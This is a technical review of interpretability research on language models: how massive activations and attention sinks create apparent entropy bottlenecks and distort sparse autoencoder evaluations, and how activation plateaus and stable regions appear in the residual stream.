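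## Very large activations: an apparent bottleneck and its effect on sparse features

In the middle layers of many language models, one measure of variety among the activations falls almost to zero and recovers only near the end of the network. Most of this drop comes from a few very large activations at one or a few token positions, though it looks like an information bottleneck. The same activations distort two common ways of judging sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are how much variance they explain and how much damage removing one of their features does.

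### How one token can lower the entropy of a whole text

The measure is called matrix-based entropy. It treats all the activations that a layer produces for one text as the rows of a matrix X. It then splits their total squared length among directions in the way that principal component analysis splits variance, but without subtracting the average activation first. If direction j captures a share p_j, the entropy is

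H(X) = −Σ p_j log₂ p_j

For a text of 512 tokens, the maximum is log₂ 512 = 9 bits, reached only when 512 directions have equal shares. A value near zero means that almost all of the squared length lies along one direction.

Long activations affect the entropy much more than short ones. Two activations at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an entropy of 1 bit. If the first grows to (10, 0), their shares of the total squared length become 100/101 and 1/101, and the entropy falls to 0.08 bits.

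*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) measured this entropy in six models of 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using 7,500 mathematical word problems. In the middle layers it fell below 0.5 bits. In most of the models, the fall came at the layer where the activation of the first token (usually a start-of-text marker) suddenly became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer. Nearly all of that length comes from a few entries, called massive activations. In Gemma 7B, the first token's activation was long from the start, and the same imbalance arose because the others shrank.

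The paper also proves that such an imbalance forces the entropy down. Let M be the squared length of the first activation, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and θ_i the angle between activation i and the first one. The alignment of the others with the first is

α = (1/R) Σ ‖x_i‖² cos² θ_i

which is 0 if they are all at right angles to it and 1 if they all lie on the same line. If σ₁² is the squared length that the best direction captures, the theorem states that

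σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The proof uses the direction of the first activation. Along this direction, the first activation contributes its whole squared length, M, and each other activation contributes ‖x_i‖² cos² θ_i. The contributions of the other activations sum to αR, so the best direction must capture at least M + αR.

Now let c = M/R. Dividing by the total squared length, M + R, shows that the best direction's share is at least p = (c + α)/(c + 1). The entropy is highest when the remaining share is spread evenly over the other directions. If there are r directions in all, this gives

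H(X) ≤ −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂(r − 1)

Suppose c = 999, α = 0 and r = 512. Then p = 0.999, and the three terms are 0.0014, 0.0100 and 0.0090, so the entropy is at most about 0.02 bits, compared with a maximum of 9. If the other 511 activations each have length 1, the first must have a length of about 714, which is well within the range seen in practice. In Pythia 410M, the measured entropy was almost equal to the bound throughout the middle layers.

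### Attention sinks

Massive activations usually occur together with attention sinks. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to move must still put its weight somewhere. In many heads, most of the weight goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink. The vector the head copies from that token is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as having a sink if at least 30% of its attention goes to the first token on average, and they call the share of such heads in a layer the sink rate. The sink rate rose to nearly 1 in the middle layers of their models.

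Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how the two are connected in the Llama and Qwen families. One or two early MLPs produce the large values. For a few entries of its output, such an MLP computes approximately

λ (s·h)²

where h is its input, s is a fixed direction and λ is very large. An input that lines up with s produces huge values in all of these entries at once, and almost any other input produces very little. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns it toward s. In all seven models that they tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can produce them too, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves. The values then stay in the residual stream until one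 of the last few layers adds similar values with the opposite sign.

Before each attention layer, the model rescales every activation vector to a standard length. If a few entries are enormous, rescaling shrinks the others to nearly zero, and the result is almost the same vector in every text. A head can easily learn to give a constant vector a high attention weight. The order in which massive activations and attention sinks appear fits this explanation. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), massive activations appear two layers before the sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama.

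To test for causation, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. The massive activations disappeared, entropy in the middle layers stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate fell from its normal 0.85 to 1 down to 0. Results in other models were similar but less clear-cut. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and removing the compression required ablating all of them. The paper also mentions cases where sinks survived even though the entropy had recovered.

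It is unclear how much variety the ablation restored, because the paper gives the entropy in bits in its text but labels its graphs "normalized entropy". If 0.4 to 0.5 is a fraction of the maximum, the activations regained nearly half of the possible variety. If it is in bits, one direction still accounted for at least 70% of the squared length after the massive activations were removed, and something other than those activations must explain this.

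An ablation like this can also do a lot of other damage. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) took the output of one early MLP in Llama-3.1-8B and removed the single direction along which massive activations vary. The model's prediction error rose from 2.6 to 10.9 nats per token, close to the 11.8 it would get by guessing evenly among all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary.

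Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by training models from scratch. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and varied how the model rescales its activations. Perplexity is a measure of prediction error, and lower is better:

| Rescaling | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each attention layer and MLP | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
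| Also after each attention layer and MLP | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| After each one, and inside attention | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Replaced by a function of each entry separately | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

Massive activations shrank to between a seventh and a fortieth of their size, but the sinks remained and the models predicted text just as well. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes earlier work in which weakening one path of the training signal also suppressed massive activations but not sinks. The ablation in LLaMA3 therefore shows how that model produces its sinks, but not that sinks need massive activations, since a model trained without them produces sinks by other means.

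### Three proposed phases

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use these observations to develop a general account of language models called Mix-Compress-Refine. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention spreads over many tokens and mixes information between them. In the next 65%, massive activations keep the entropy low and attention sinks keep most heads from moving much information between tokens. In the last 15%, the other tokens' activations grow until they are comparable in length to the first token's, and many heads attend sharply to the current or previous token.

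The change in attention is well supported. A measure of how widely heads spread their attention fell from 0.7–0.75 in the early layers to 0.3–0.4 once massive activations appeared. But the boundaries between phases are rough, and in some models the mixing phase lasts only one layer.

The researchers also use this account to explain why different tasks work best at different depths. When they converted intermediate activations directly into next-token predictions, the predictions kept improving up to the last layer, with perplexity falling from above 10,000 to between 10 and 25. Linear probes for classifying texts and answering multiple-choice questions did best between 25% and 75% of the way through the network. The researchers attribute this to compression, which they say discards irrelevant detail and makes the important features easier to read.

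### Have the other tokens lost information?

This explanation requires the activations of ordinary tokens to be compressed, and the entropy cannot show that. If the 511 shorter activations in the worked example above are all at right angles to one another, their entropy on their own is log₂ 511, or 9.0 bits, the maximum possible. Adding the one long activation lowers the entropy of the whole matrix to 0.02 bits without changing any of them. The measured entropy can therefore fall without any loss of information, as in the dispute over tanh networks.

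The large activation also carries little information about the text. The first position cannot attend to later ones, so if every text begins with the same marker, the first activation is the same for every text.

A better test is to leave out the first position. Delisle and Tan did this when computing the first principal component (PC1) of activations from many texts. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 accounted for 97% of the variance with the first position included and 3% without it. The activations of the other tokens were spread over many directions, so in this model the apparent bottleneck comes from the first position alone.

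In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 still accounted for 99.7% of the variance when the first position was left out, probably because massive activations also occur at other positions, as Sun and colleagues found for punctuation. In a related model, Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed the longest 0.8% of activations regardless of position, and PC1's share at one layer fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. They don't report the same check for Qwen-2.5-7B, so its ordinary tokens could still be compressed. The result for Llama depends on its start marker. Without one, leaving out the first position lowered PC1's share only from 98% to 91%.

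The probe results are also evidence against a serious loss of information, since the probes did best in the layers with the lowest entropy. They don't rule out the loss of details that the probe tasks didn't need. But low entropy that comes from the first token cannot explain why the other tokens are easier to classify.

PC1 is still essential to the model. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, replacing every activation's PC1 value with the overall average raised the prediction error from 2.6 nats to 4.6. Replacing it with the average for the same token position left the error at 2.6. The model needs a large value at the first position, but that value works like a constant and contains no information about the particular text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using the average for the position raised the error from 2.6 nats to 4.4, and using the overall average raised it to 8.4. The average for the position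 presumably works less well in Qwen because the positions of its massive activations change from text to text.

Attention sinks may be a different kind of bottleneck. If most heads in the middle layers copy almost nothing, little information moves between tokens in those layers, although the residual stream keeps the information each token already has.

### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Delisle and Tan found that SAEs often don't devote a single feature to the few constant values, though doing so would make those values harmless. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of ten models, using a common variant called TopK. A TopK SAE keeps only the largest feature strengths for each activation, here 64, and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising total feature strength. For each model, they trained several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds, which set the starting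 weights and the order of the training data.

They then ranked the features by how much ablating each one raised the model's prediction error. Researchers use rankings like this to decide which features to study, or which to remove from a classifier that relies on an unwanted cue. They counted a feature as shared with another run if that run had a feature with a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7).

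In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features picked at random. This is the opposite of what we would expect, since features that matter to the model should be the easiest to find again.

The cause is that an SAE can rebuild PC1 in many equally good ways. Suppose that PC1 is the direction (1, 0, 0) and the activation is (12, 0, 0). One feature along PC1 with strength 12 rebuilds it exactly. So do two features of strength 10:

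10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 10 × (0.6, −0.8, 0) = (12, 0, 0)

The parts outside PC1 cancel. A second run might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. The cosine between a feature from the first pair and one from the second is only 0.36, so none of them would count as shared. Infinitely many pairs work this way, and larger groups can too. All of these solutions have zero error and stay well within the limit of 64 features, so the TopK objective doesn't favor any of them.

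The example also shows why these features look important. Removing one of the first pair leaves (6, −8, 0), which is 6 units short along PC1 and 8 units off in a perpendicular direction. Most of the squared error, 64 out of 100, lies outside PC1, where the original activation was zero, because ablating one feature breaks a cancellation that exists only inside the SAE.

Delisle and Tan checked whether this happens in practice by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this caused 88% to 100% of the damage done by removing whole features. When they removed 141 PC1-aligned features from Qwen together, the parts outside PC1 largely cancelled out, and most of the damage came from losing PC1 itself.

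Features that pointed partly along PC1 made up about 1% of each dictionary but 94% of GPT-2's top 50. At most 2.6% of these partly aligned features recurred in another run, while the rare features that pointed almost exactly along PC1 recurred every time. In GPT-2, the problem was also confined to the first position. Leaving that position out of the importance calculation, with the same SAEs, raised sharing among the top 50 from 5.5% to 70%.

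The effect depends on the model, the layer and the type of ablation. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 accounts for less of the variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, 96% did. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's nonzero strengths with other nonzero strengths of that feature, rather than with zero, sharing was already 83% in GPT-2 but still only 28% in Pythia-1.4B.

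### How 99.96% explained can hide 33% unexplained

The usual score for an SAE is the share of the activations' variance that it explains. Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance, and let U be the fraction of variance left unexplained. PC1 is at right angles to all the other directions, so the squared errors simply add up:

U_total = w₁ U_PC1 + (1 − w₁) U_rest

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, because errors there would be very costly. In these experiments, less than 0.3% of the total error was along PC1. Dropping that term and rearranging gives

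U_rest / U_total ≈ 1/(1 − w₁)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888, so the factor is about 890. The SAE left only 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, but multiplied by 890, that is 33% of the variance outside PC1, where nearly all the information about the text is. In every model measured, the actual ratio between these two fractions was within 0.2% of this formula.

The table compares five of the models. The last two columns show the effect of a remedy described below, called a bypass:

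| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Unexplained outside PC1 | Top 50 shared, before and after bypass | Whole dictionary shared, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14% | 5.5% → 73% | 47% → 44% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 23% | 6% → 92% | 63% → 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 26% | 39.5% → 94.5% | 66% → 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33% | 6% → 99.5% | 48% → 61% |
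| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 22% | 92% → 94.5% | 58% → 61% |

Qwen's SAE explains the largest share of variance of the five and Gemma's explains the smallest, but when PC1 is excluded, Qwen's explains the smallest share and Gemma's the second largest.

Many published SAEs avoid most of this problem because their developers normalised the activations or left out special tokens. The median ratio of the error figure outside PC1 to the total figure was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Llama Scope, the first Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2.

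### Two remedies

One remedy is to bring back a penalty on total feature strength. In the example above, the single feature along PC1 has a strength of 12, while each pair has a total strength of 20, so a penalty favours the single feature. Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2. The share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 6% with no penalty to 15%, 52% and 95% at penalty weights of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. The number of active features and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%.

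However, the penalty increased the number of features pointing partly along PC1 from 65 to about 1,300 per run, instead of producing one clean PC1 feature. These features, which are involved in rebuilding PC1, had become reproducible but still filled 73% of the top 50 in the ranking.

The other remedy, the PC1 bypass, removes the PC1 component from each activation, trains the SAE on the remainder, and adds the component back before the activation returns to the model. In the models where important features had been less reproducible than average, sharing among the top 50 features rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

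The SAEs also became more accurate. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models. Replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's reconstructions damaged its predictions 44% less. On a massive activation, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features to represent PC1, and the bypass frees them to represent the rest of the activation. The bypass also gives the SAE an advantage of one extra number per activation, the PC1 value. With 63 active features plus that number, Qwen's SAE kept over 99% of the improvement, and the SAEs for three other models kept 68% to 80%.

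For an existing SAE, it is enough to leave features with noticeable PC1 alignment out of the ranking. This excludes at most 4% of the dictionary, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recur. The new top features have much smaller individual effects, as expected if the old ones were important because of broken cancellations. In GPT-2, the average rise in prediction error per feature was 0.013 nats, compared with 0.097 for the old ones.

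The new rankings are more useful for changing what a model does, at least in a simple test. Delisle and Tan picked five features from the top 50 of each ranking and altered them to switch a model's choice of verb between "is" and "are". An edit succeeded only if it worked when the subject changed between singular and plural, and had no effect when only another noun changed. Edits to features from the original rankings never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With PC1-aligned features excluded, the success rates were 9%, 32% and 4%. In Gemma-2-2B, which didn't have the original problem, the rate was about 65% with both rankings.

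Other benefits were less consistent. With the bypass, written descriptions of the top features predicted when those features would be active better in GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models, but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers built on 20 features chosen by how much information they gave about a label did about equally well with and without the bypass, so the confound mainly affects methods that select features by ablation.

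### What still changes from run to run

The bypass hardly affects the rest of the dictionary. Across whole dictionaries, still only 44% to 68% of the features in one run had a close match in another.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had already described this wider problem. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights, and matched the features of each pair one-to-one to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared only if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this stricter standard, 42% of features were shared between SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on Pythia-160M, and 30% between SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Among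 nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

Massive activations probably explain little of this. Paulo and Belrose mostly studied the outputs of single MLPs, while massive activations build up in the residual stream, and only one or two early MLPs write them. But the two papers agree that SAEs trained with a strength penalty are more stable than TopK SAEs. In every model Delisle and Tan tested, SAEs trained with the penalty shared 95% to 100% of their top 50 features, and they shared more of their whole dictionaries than TopK SAEs did. In Pythia-1.4B, however, a penalty weight high enough to make 93% of the dictionary recur left only about 8 features active at a time and more than half of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

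Too little training data may explain some of the remaining variation. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's, compared with 29% for an SAE trained on 50 million. Delisle and Tan used 5 million activations and reused each one about 16 times, so more data might have raised their figures. More data wouldn't remove all the variation, since Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens and still found that most features differed.

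Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, separate runs converge on the same features if several conditions hold. One condition is that all the best solutions use the same features. The two pairs that rebuild PC1 equally well violate it, so even unlimited data would not favor one pair over the other. Other features in the dictionary may also have equally good alternatives, on a smaller scale. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable features contribute little to rebuilding activations or predicting text, and lie in subspaces that do recur between runs. If so, different SAEs often find the same small region of activation space but divide it into different features.

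Features that appear in only one run can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose found one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted well where it would be active. Its nearest counterpart in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model has no feature for these abbreviations.

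## Regions of activation space where the output barely changes

When researchers look for a language model's decision boundaries by moving an early-layer activation, the output often barely changes over a long distance and then changes abruptly. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel described this in GPT-2 small in an informal report in July 2024 and called the flat stretches activation plateaus. Later papers also call them stable regions.

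### Mixing two activations

The basic experiment comes from Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. It starts with two prompts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". The model's top prediction is "quiet" after the first prompt and "a" after the second. The experiment has four steps:

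1. Run the model on both prompts and record the residual stream at the last position after the first layer. Call these activations A and B.
2. Mix them in proportion α, which gives A + α(B − A).
3. Run the model on the first prompt again, patching in the mixture in place of A.
4. Measure how far the last layer's activation has moved from where it was in the ordinary run.

If F(X) is the last layer's activation after patching in X, the distance is

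d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

At α = 0 nothing has changed, so the distance d is zero. At α = 1 the patched run is the same as an ordinary run on the second prompt, because the prompts share all their earlier tokens. Janiak and colleagues calculated d for 50 evenly spaced values of α and divided by d(1), so that every curve runs from 0 to 1. If the output changed in proportion to the mixture, the curve would be a straight line with a slope of 1.

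In Qwen2-0.5B, three pairs of prompts that Janiak and colleagues chose as dissimilar each gave a flat stretch, a sharp jump and another flat stretch. The logit difference between the top two predictions followed a similar curve, so the model's prediction also changes at the jump. Three pairs of similar prompts, including one about a cloud of "mist" or "dust", gave nearly straight lines. The researchers conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions and that similar prompts usually share one.

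"Similar" seems to refer to what the model predicts next more than to what the words mean. One dissimilar pair ends in "call her" and "call him". The pronouns are close in meaning, but the model's top prediction is "mom" after "call her" and a full stop after "call him".

In a larger sample of unrelated passages, pairs whose curves never had a slope above 1.2 consistently shared their last token, often "the" or a comma, while pairs whose slope exceeded 10 at some point had different last tokens. After one layer, an activation probably still represents mainly the current token, so part of the apparent sorting by meaning may be sorting by token. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest this is because more capable models make more precise predictions even for similar prompts.

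The output can also change gradually. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, mixed the input vectors for "apples" and "bananas" and asked Llama 3 8B whether the result was red. The answer shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no". When they asked for its most common colour, the model answered "red" at the "apples" end, "yellow" at the "bananas" end and "green" in between. So a path between two activations can pass through outputs that neither end produces. Measuring d(α) would not reveal this, because it is only the distance from the starting output. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, since Marro and colleagues changed a word in the middle of the prompt, before the first layer.

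### Sharper with size and training

To see whether the jump was general, Janiak and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books on OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. In larger models, the median curve was steeper and the median of the curves' maximum slopes was higher. A maximum slope of 8 could mean that 80% of the change happens within a tenth of the path.

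The earlier tokens in these pairs also differ. At α = 1, the last position therefore has an activation from the second passage while all earlier positions still have activations from the first, a combination that ordinary text would rarely if ever produce.

Checkpoints of the two OLMo models showed that the jump develops during training. With random weights the curves were close to straight lines, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the jump. The curves became steeper as training went on, and this steepening levelled off earlier in the smaller model.

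Steeper median curves could mean that more pairs have a boundary between them or that existing boundaries have sharpened. To investigate, Janiak and colleagues took flat slices of OLMo-7B's activation space, each through three real activations, and coloured each point by how closely its output resembled the outputs at those three. In the untrained model, the colours changed gradually. As training progressed, patches of solid colour formed and their borders sharpened, and in some slices a patch seemed to split in two.

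A slice has two dimensions, while the residual stream of OLMo-7B has 4,096. The flat end of a curve shows that the output is insensitive to movement toward one other prompt, but not how large the region is in other directions or whether it is closed.

Mixing along a straight line also shortens the activation. If A and B have equal length and are at right angles, the midpoint is 29% shorter than either, and this shortening could cause part of the effect. Most later experiments instead rotate the activation, which keeps its length constant or nearly so, and plateaus still appear.

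### One jump across many linear pieces

A network of ReLU neurons has another kind of boundary, where a neuron switches on or off. For each neuron in the first layer, this boundary is a hyperplane. Within a region where no neuron switches, the whole network reduces to one matrix multiplication plus a constant. Each such region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed polytopes as the basic units for explaining networks. They argued that explanations based only on directions leave out the nonlinear functions, which can give the same direction different effects in different polytopes. But the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so an explanation would have to group them.

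A small example shows how a stable region can contain several polytopes. Suppose that a layer takes one number x and computes

f(x) = ReLU(5x − 2) − ReLU(5x − 3)

The output is 0 up to x = 0.4, rises with a slope of 5 until x = 0.6, and stays at 1 after that. If a second layer applies the same function to the result, the final output rises only between x = 0.48 and x = 0.52, with a slope of 25. Neurons switch at 0.4, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.6, which divides the line into five linear pieces, but the final output changes in only one of them. It doesn't change at all around 0.4 and 0.6, where the first layer's neurons switch.

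Qwen2's MLPs use smooth gates instead of ReLU, so its regions are only approximately polytopes, and a gate's sign roughly indicates whether it is on. Janiak and colleagues compared the signs of the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B at the two ends of each path. Typically, hundreds or thousands of the layer's 4,864 gates changed sign, while the output seemed to cross just one boundary. The count is a minimum because it leaves out the other 23 layers and any gate that changed sign and then changed back.

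They take this as evidence that stable regions are much larger than polytopes. However, the count doesn't show where along the path the gates switched. If nearly all of them switched at the jump, the polytope boundaries would be bunched at the edge of a stable region, and there might be few in its interior.

### How the jump builds up

An informal follow-up on GPT-2 Large, posted on a web forum in 2025, looked for the parts of the model that produce the jump. The researchers recorded the curve after every layer. It started almost straight, and each layer flattened the ends and steepened the middle a little more, much as the second layer does in the example above. The jump was sharper with more layers between the patch and the measurement, and early layers contributed more than late ones.

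They then froze one type of component at a time by replacing its output in each layer with the average over all the mixtures, so that the output no longer depended on α. Freezing the attention outputs hardly changed the curve, but freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus. The jump therefore requires MLP outputs that vary with the mixture. This doesn't narrow down the cause much, because the residual stream carries the mixture forward unchanged and the MLPs are the main components that could bend the curve. Attention could have done it too, since small changes in its scores can switch a head from one token to another, but in this model it apparently didn't.

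The follow-up also measured the MLPs' sensitivity using the norm of the Jacobian. The Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output number changes per small change in each input number, and its norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the one-number example, the first layer's Jacobian norm is 0 on the flat stretches and 5 on the slope. In GPT-2 Large, the norm peaked at the same values of α as the jump. The peak was narrower in later layers, but this is because the earlier layers had already pushed most of the mixtures toward one end or the other, leaving few near the boundary.

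The number of neurons switching on or off per unit of distance also rose moderately at the jump. Polytope boundaries are therefore denser there, as Black and colleagues had predicted for places where meaning changes. The published curves show only a few prompt pairs in one model, so they are more useful for deciding where to look than for drawing conclusions about language models in general.

Trained classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and Rubinfien (2023) found that these networks stretch the space around the boundaries between classes. They also proved that infinitely wide networks with random weights treat the input space in a highly symmetric way, and that training breaks this symmetry. The symmetry before training fits the nearly straight curves of untrained language models.

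### Activations assembled from sparse features

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because a model that computes with features in superposition should need some way to suppress the interference between them before it accumulates. Small disturbances to a real activation should therefore have little effect. When they rotated real activations in random directions, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Activations drawn from a normal distribution had no plateau.

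A commenter on the report objected that a well-behaved model with linear features would give the same results without superposition. Heimersheim agreed that superposition was not the only possible explanation, but thought some form of error correction was still needed. He also lost confidence in the report's other main result, that models are more sensitive to movement toward another real activation than to movement in a random direction.

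The report's main graphs also have a measurement problem, because they show the KL divergence between predicted probabilities. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that this measure produces a step-like curve even when the last layer's activation moves in a straight line, with no later layers to create a plateau. They therefore relied on distances between activations, as Janiak and colleagues did.

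They mainly asked whether an activation assembled from SAE features would behave like a real one. They encoded a real activation from GPT-2 small, noted its active features and their strengths, and replaced the features with others. In the simplest version, they chose the replacements at random. In the second, they replaced each feature with one that was active about as often. In the third, they also imitated the angles between the strongest feature and the rest.

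In the first test, they moved real activations toward these targets and recorded where the output changed fastest, averaged over 1,000 runs. They did this once in steps of fixed length and once in steps of 1% of the way to the target. The last two columns give the largest gap between the cumulative distribution for each target and the one for real targets, so a lower number means a closer match:

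| Target | Fastest change, fixed steps | Fastest change, % of the way | Gap, fixed steps | Gap, % of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw from a normal distribution | 52 | 65 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Random features | 51 | 55 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Features matched for frequency | 50 | 57 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Matched for frequency and angles | 43 | 56 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

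With steps of fixed length, synthetic targets that imitated the angles looked almost like real activations. But those targets were also closer to the starting point than the ones matched only for frequency. When steps were measured as a fraction of the distance to the target, most of the advantage disappeared, and random features resembled real activations slightly more than the most elaborate version did. All three versions did better than targets drawn from the normal distribution, so SAE features capture something that the model responds to.

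The second test started from the synthetic activations and moved them in random directions. Real activations had the widest plateaus. Plateaus were about as narrow for activations matched for frequency and angles as for draws from the normal distribution, and even narrower for those matched only for frequency. Errors in the SAE's reconstructions explained little of the difference.

This result limits what a list of features can explain. A list may reconstruct a particular real activation well, but swapping in other individually plausible features doesn't produce an activation that the model responds to as it would to a real one. Which features occur together, and at what strengths, must also matter. The missing structure could be fairly simple, because Giglemiani and colleagues didn't match which features tend to be active together and reproduced the angles only roughly. They also tested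 only one layer of one small model with one set of SAEs.

### Larger models in 2026

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They rotated one activation into another while keeping its length fixed, and measured how fast the output of a block of middle layers changed. The path between two real activations usually crossed a barrier, where the output changed quickly, and the output changed slowly on either side of it. Between two synthetic activations there was generally no barrier, and the output changed slowly along the whole path.

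Some of the synthetic activations were random draws with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and others took each coordinate from a different real activation. The height of the barrier alone distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.996, depending on the model and the kind of synthetic activation. So the difference Giglemiani and colleagues found between real and synthetic activations also exists in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, though these synthetic activations didn't use SAE features.

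In many layers, synthetic activations became shorter, while real ones normally become longer. Over several layers, the synthetic activations gradually began to lengthen as real ones do. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction that pulls unusual activations back toward the regions occupied by activations from real text. The measurements are consistent with that interpretation, but a similar growth rate doesn't show that an activation has regained any particular meaning.

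Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether plateaus end sooner along features than along mixtures of features. They estimated feature directions from matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", rotated activations along them at an early layer, and found the angle at which the output had changed by a set amount. They then fitted a model in which the response to a disturbance depends on

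w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ

where v₁ and v₂ are its sizes along two directions and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. If p is 2 and the sensitivities are equal, a mixture has the same effect as a single direction. If p is larger, the mixture has less effect. An equal mixture of total size s has size s/√2 along each direction. To match a disturbance of size 1 along one of them, it needs 2(s/√2)ᵖ = 1, which gives

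s = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

The median p in Gemma-2-9B was 2.30 for the directions from matched sentences and 2.19 for SAE features, compared with 1.97 to 2.02 for principal components and two kinds of random direction. At p = 2.3, s is 1.05, so a mixture has to be only 5% larger than a single feature to end the plateau. The difference between features and other directions is therefore small, but the result for matched sentences held in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

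The preference could be stronger than it appears if the features were poorly estimated. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with a high p, they found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They also note that plateaus could come from a general robustness unrelated to correcting interference.

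Janiak and colleagues saw similar jumps in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and gave no details. Gemma-2-9B does have plateaus when measured with the newer method. That method rotates activations along chosen directions instead of mixing two prompts, so the exception may depend on the model version or on how the activation is moved.

### Boundaries along a known direction

Two arbitrary prompts may differ in many ways, so a jump in the output between them doesn't show which difference the model responded to. Researchers can narrow this down by moving along a direction they already understand, or by studying a decision whose inputs they know, such as when to end a line of text.

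Finlayson and colleagues subtracted the average activation on English Wikipedia from the average on Chinese Wikipedia at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. Along this direction, they found two stretches where the output changes slowly, with a barrier between them. The model predicted English tokens in one stretch and Chinese tokens in the other.

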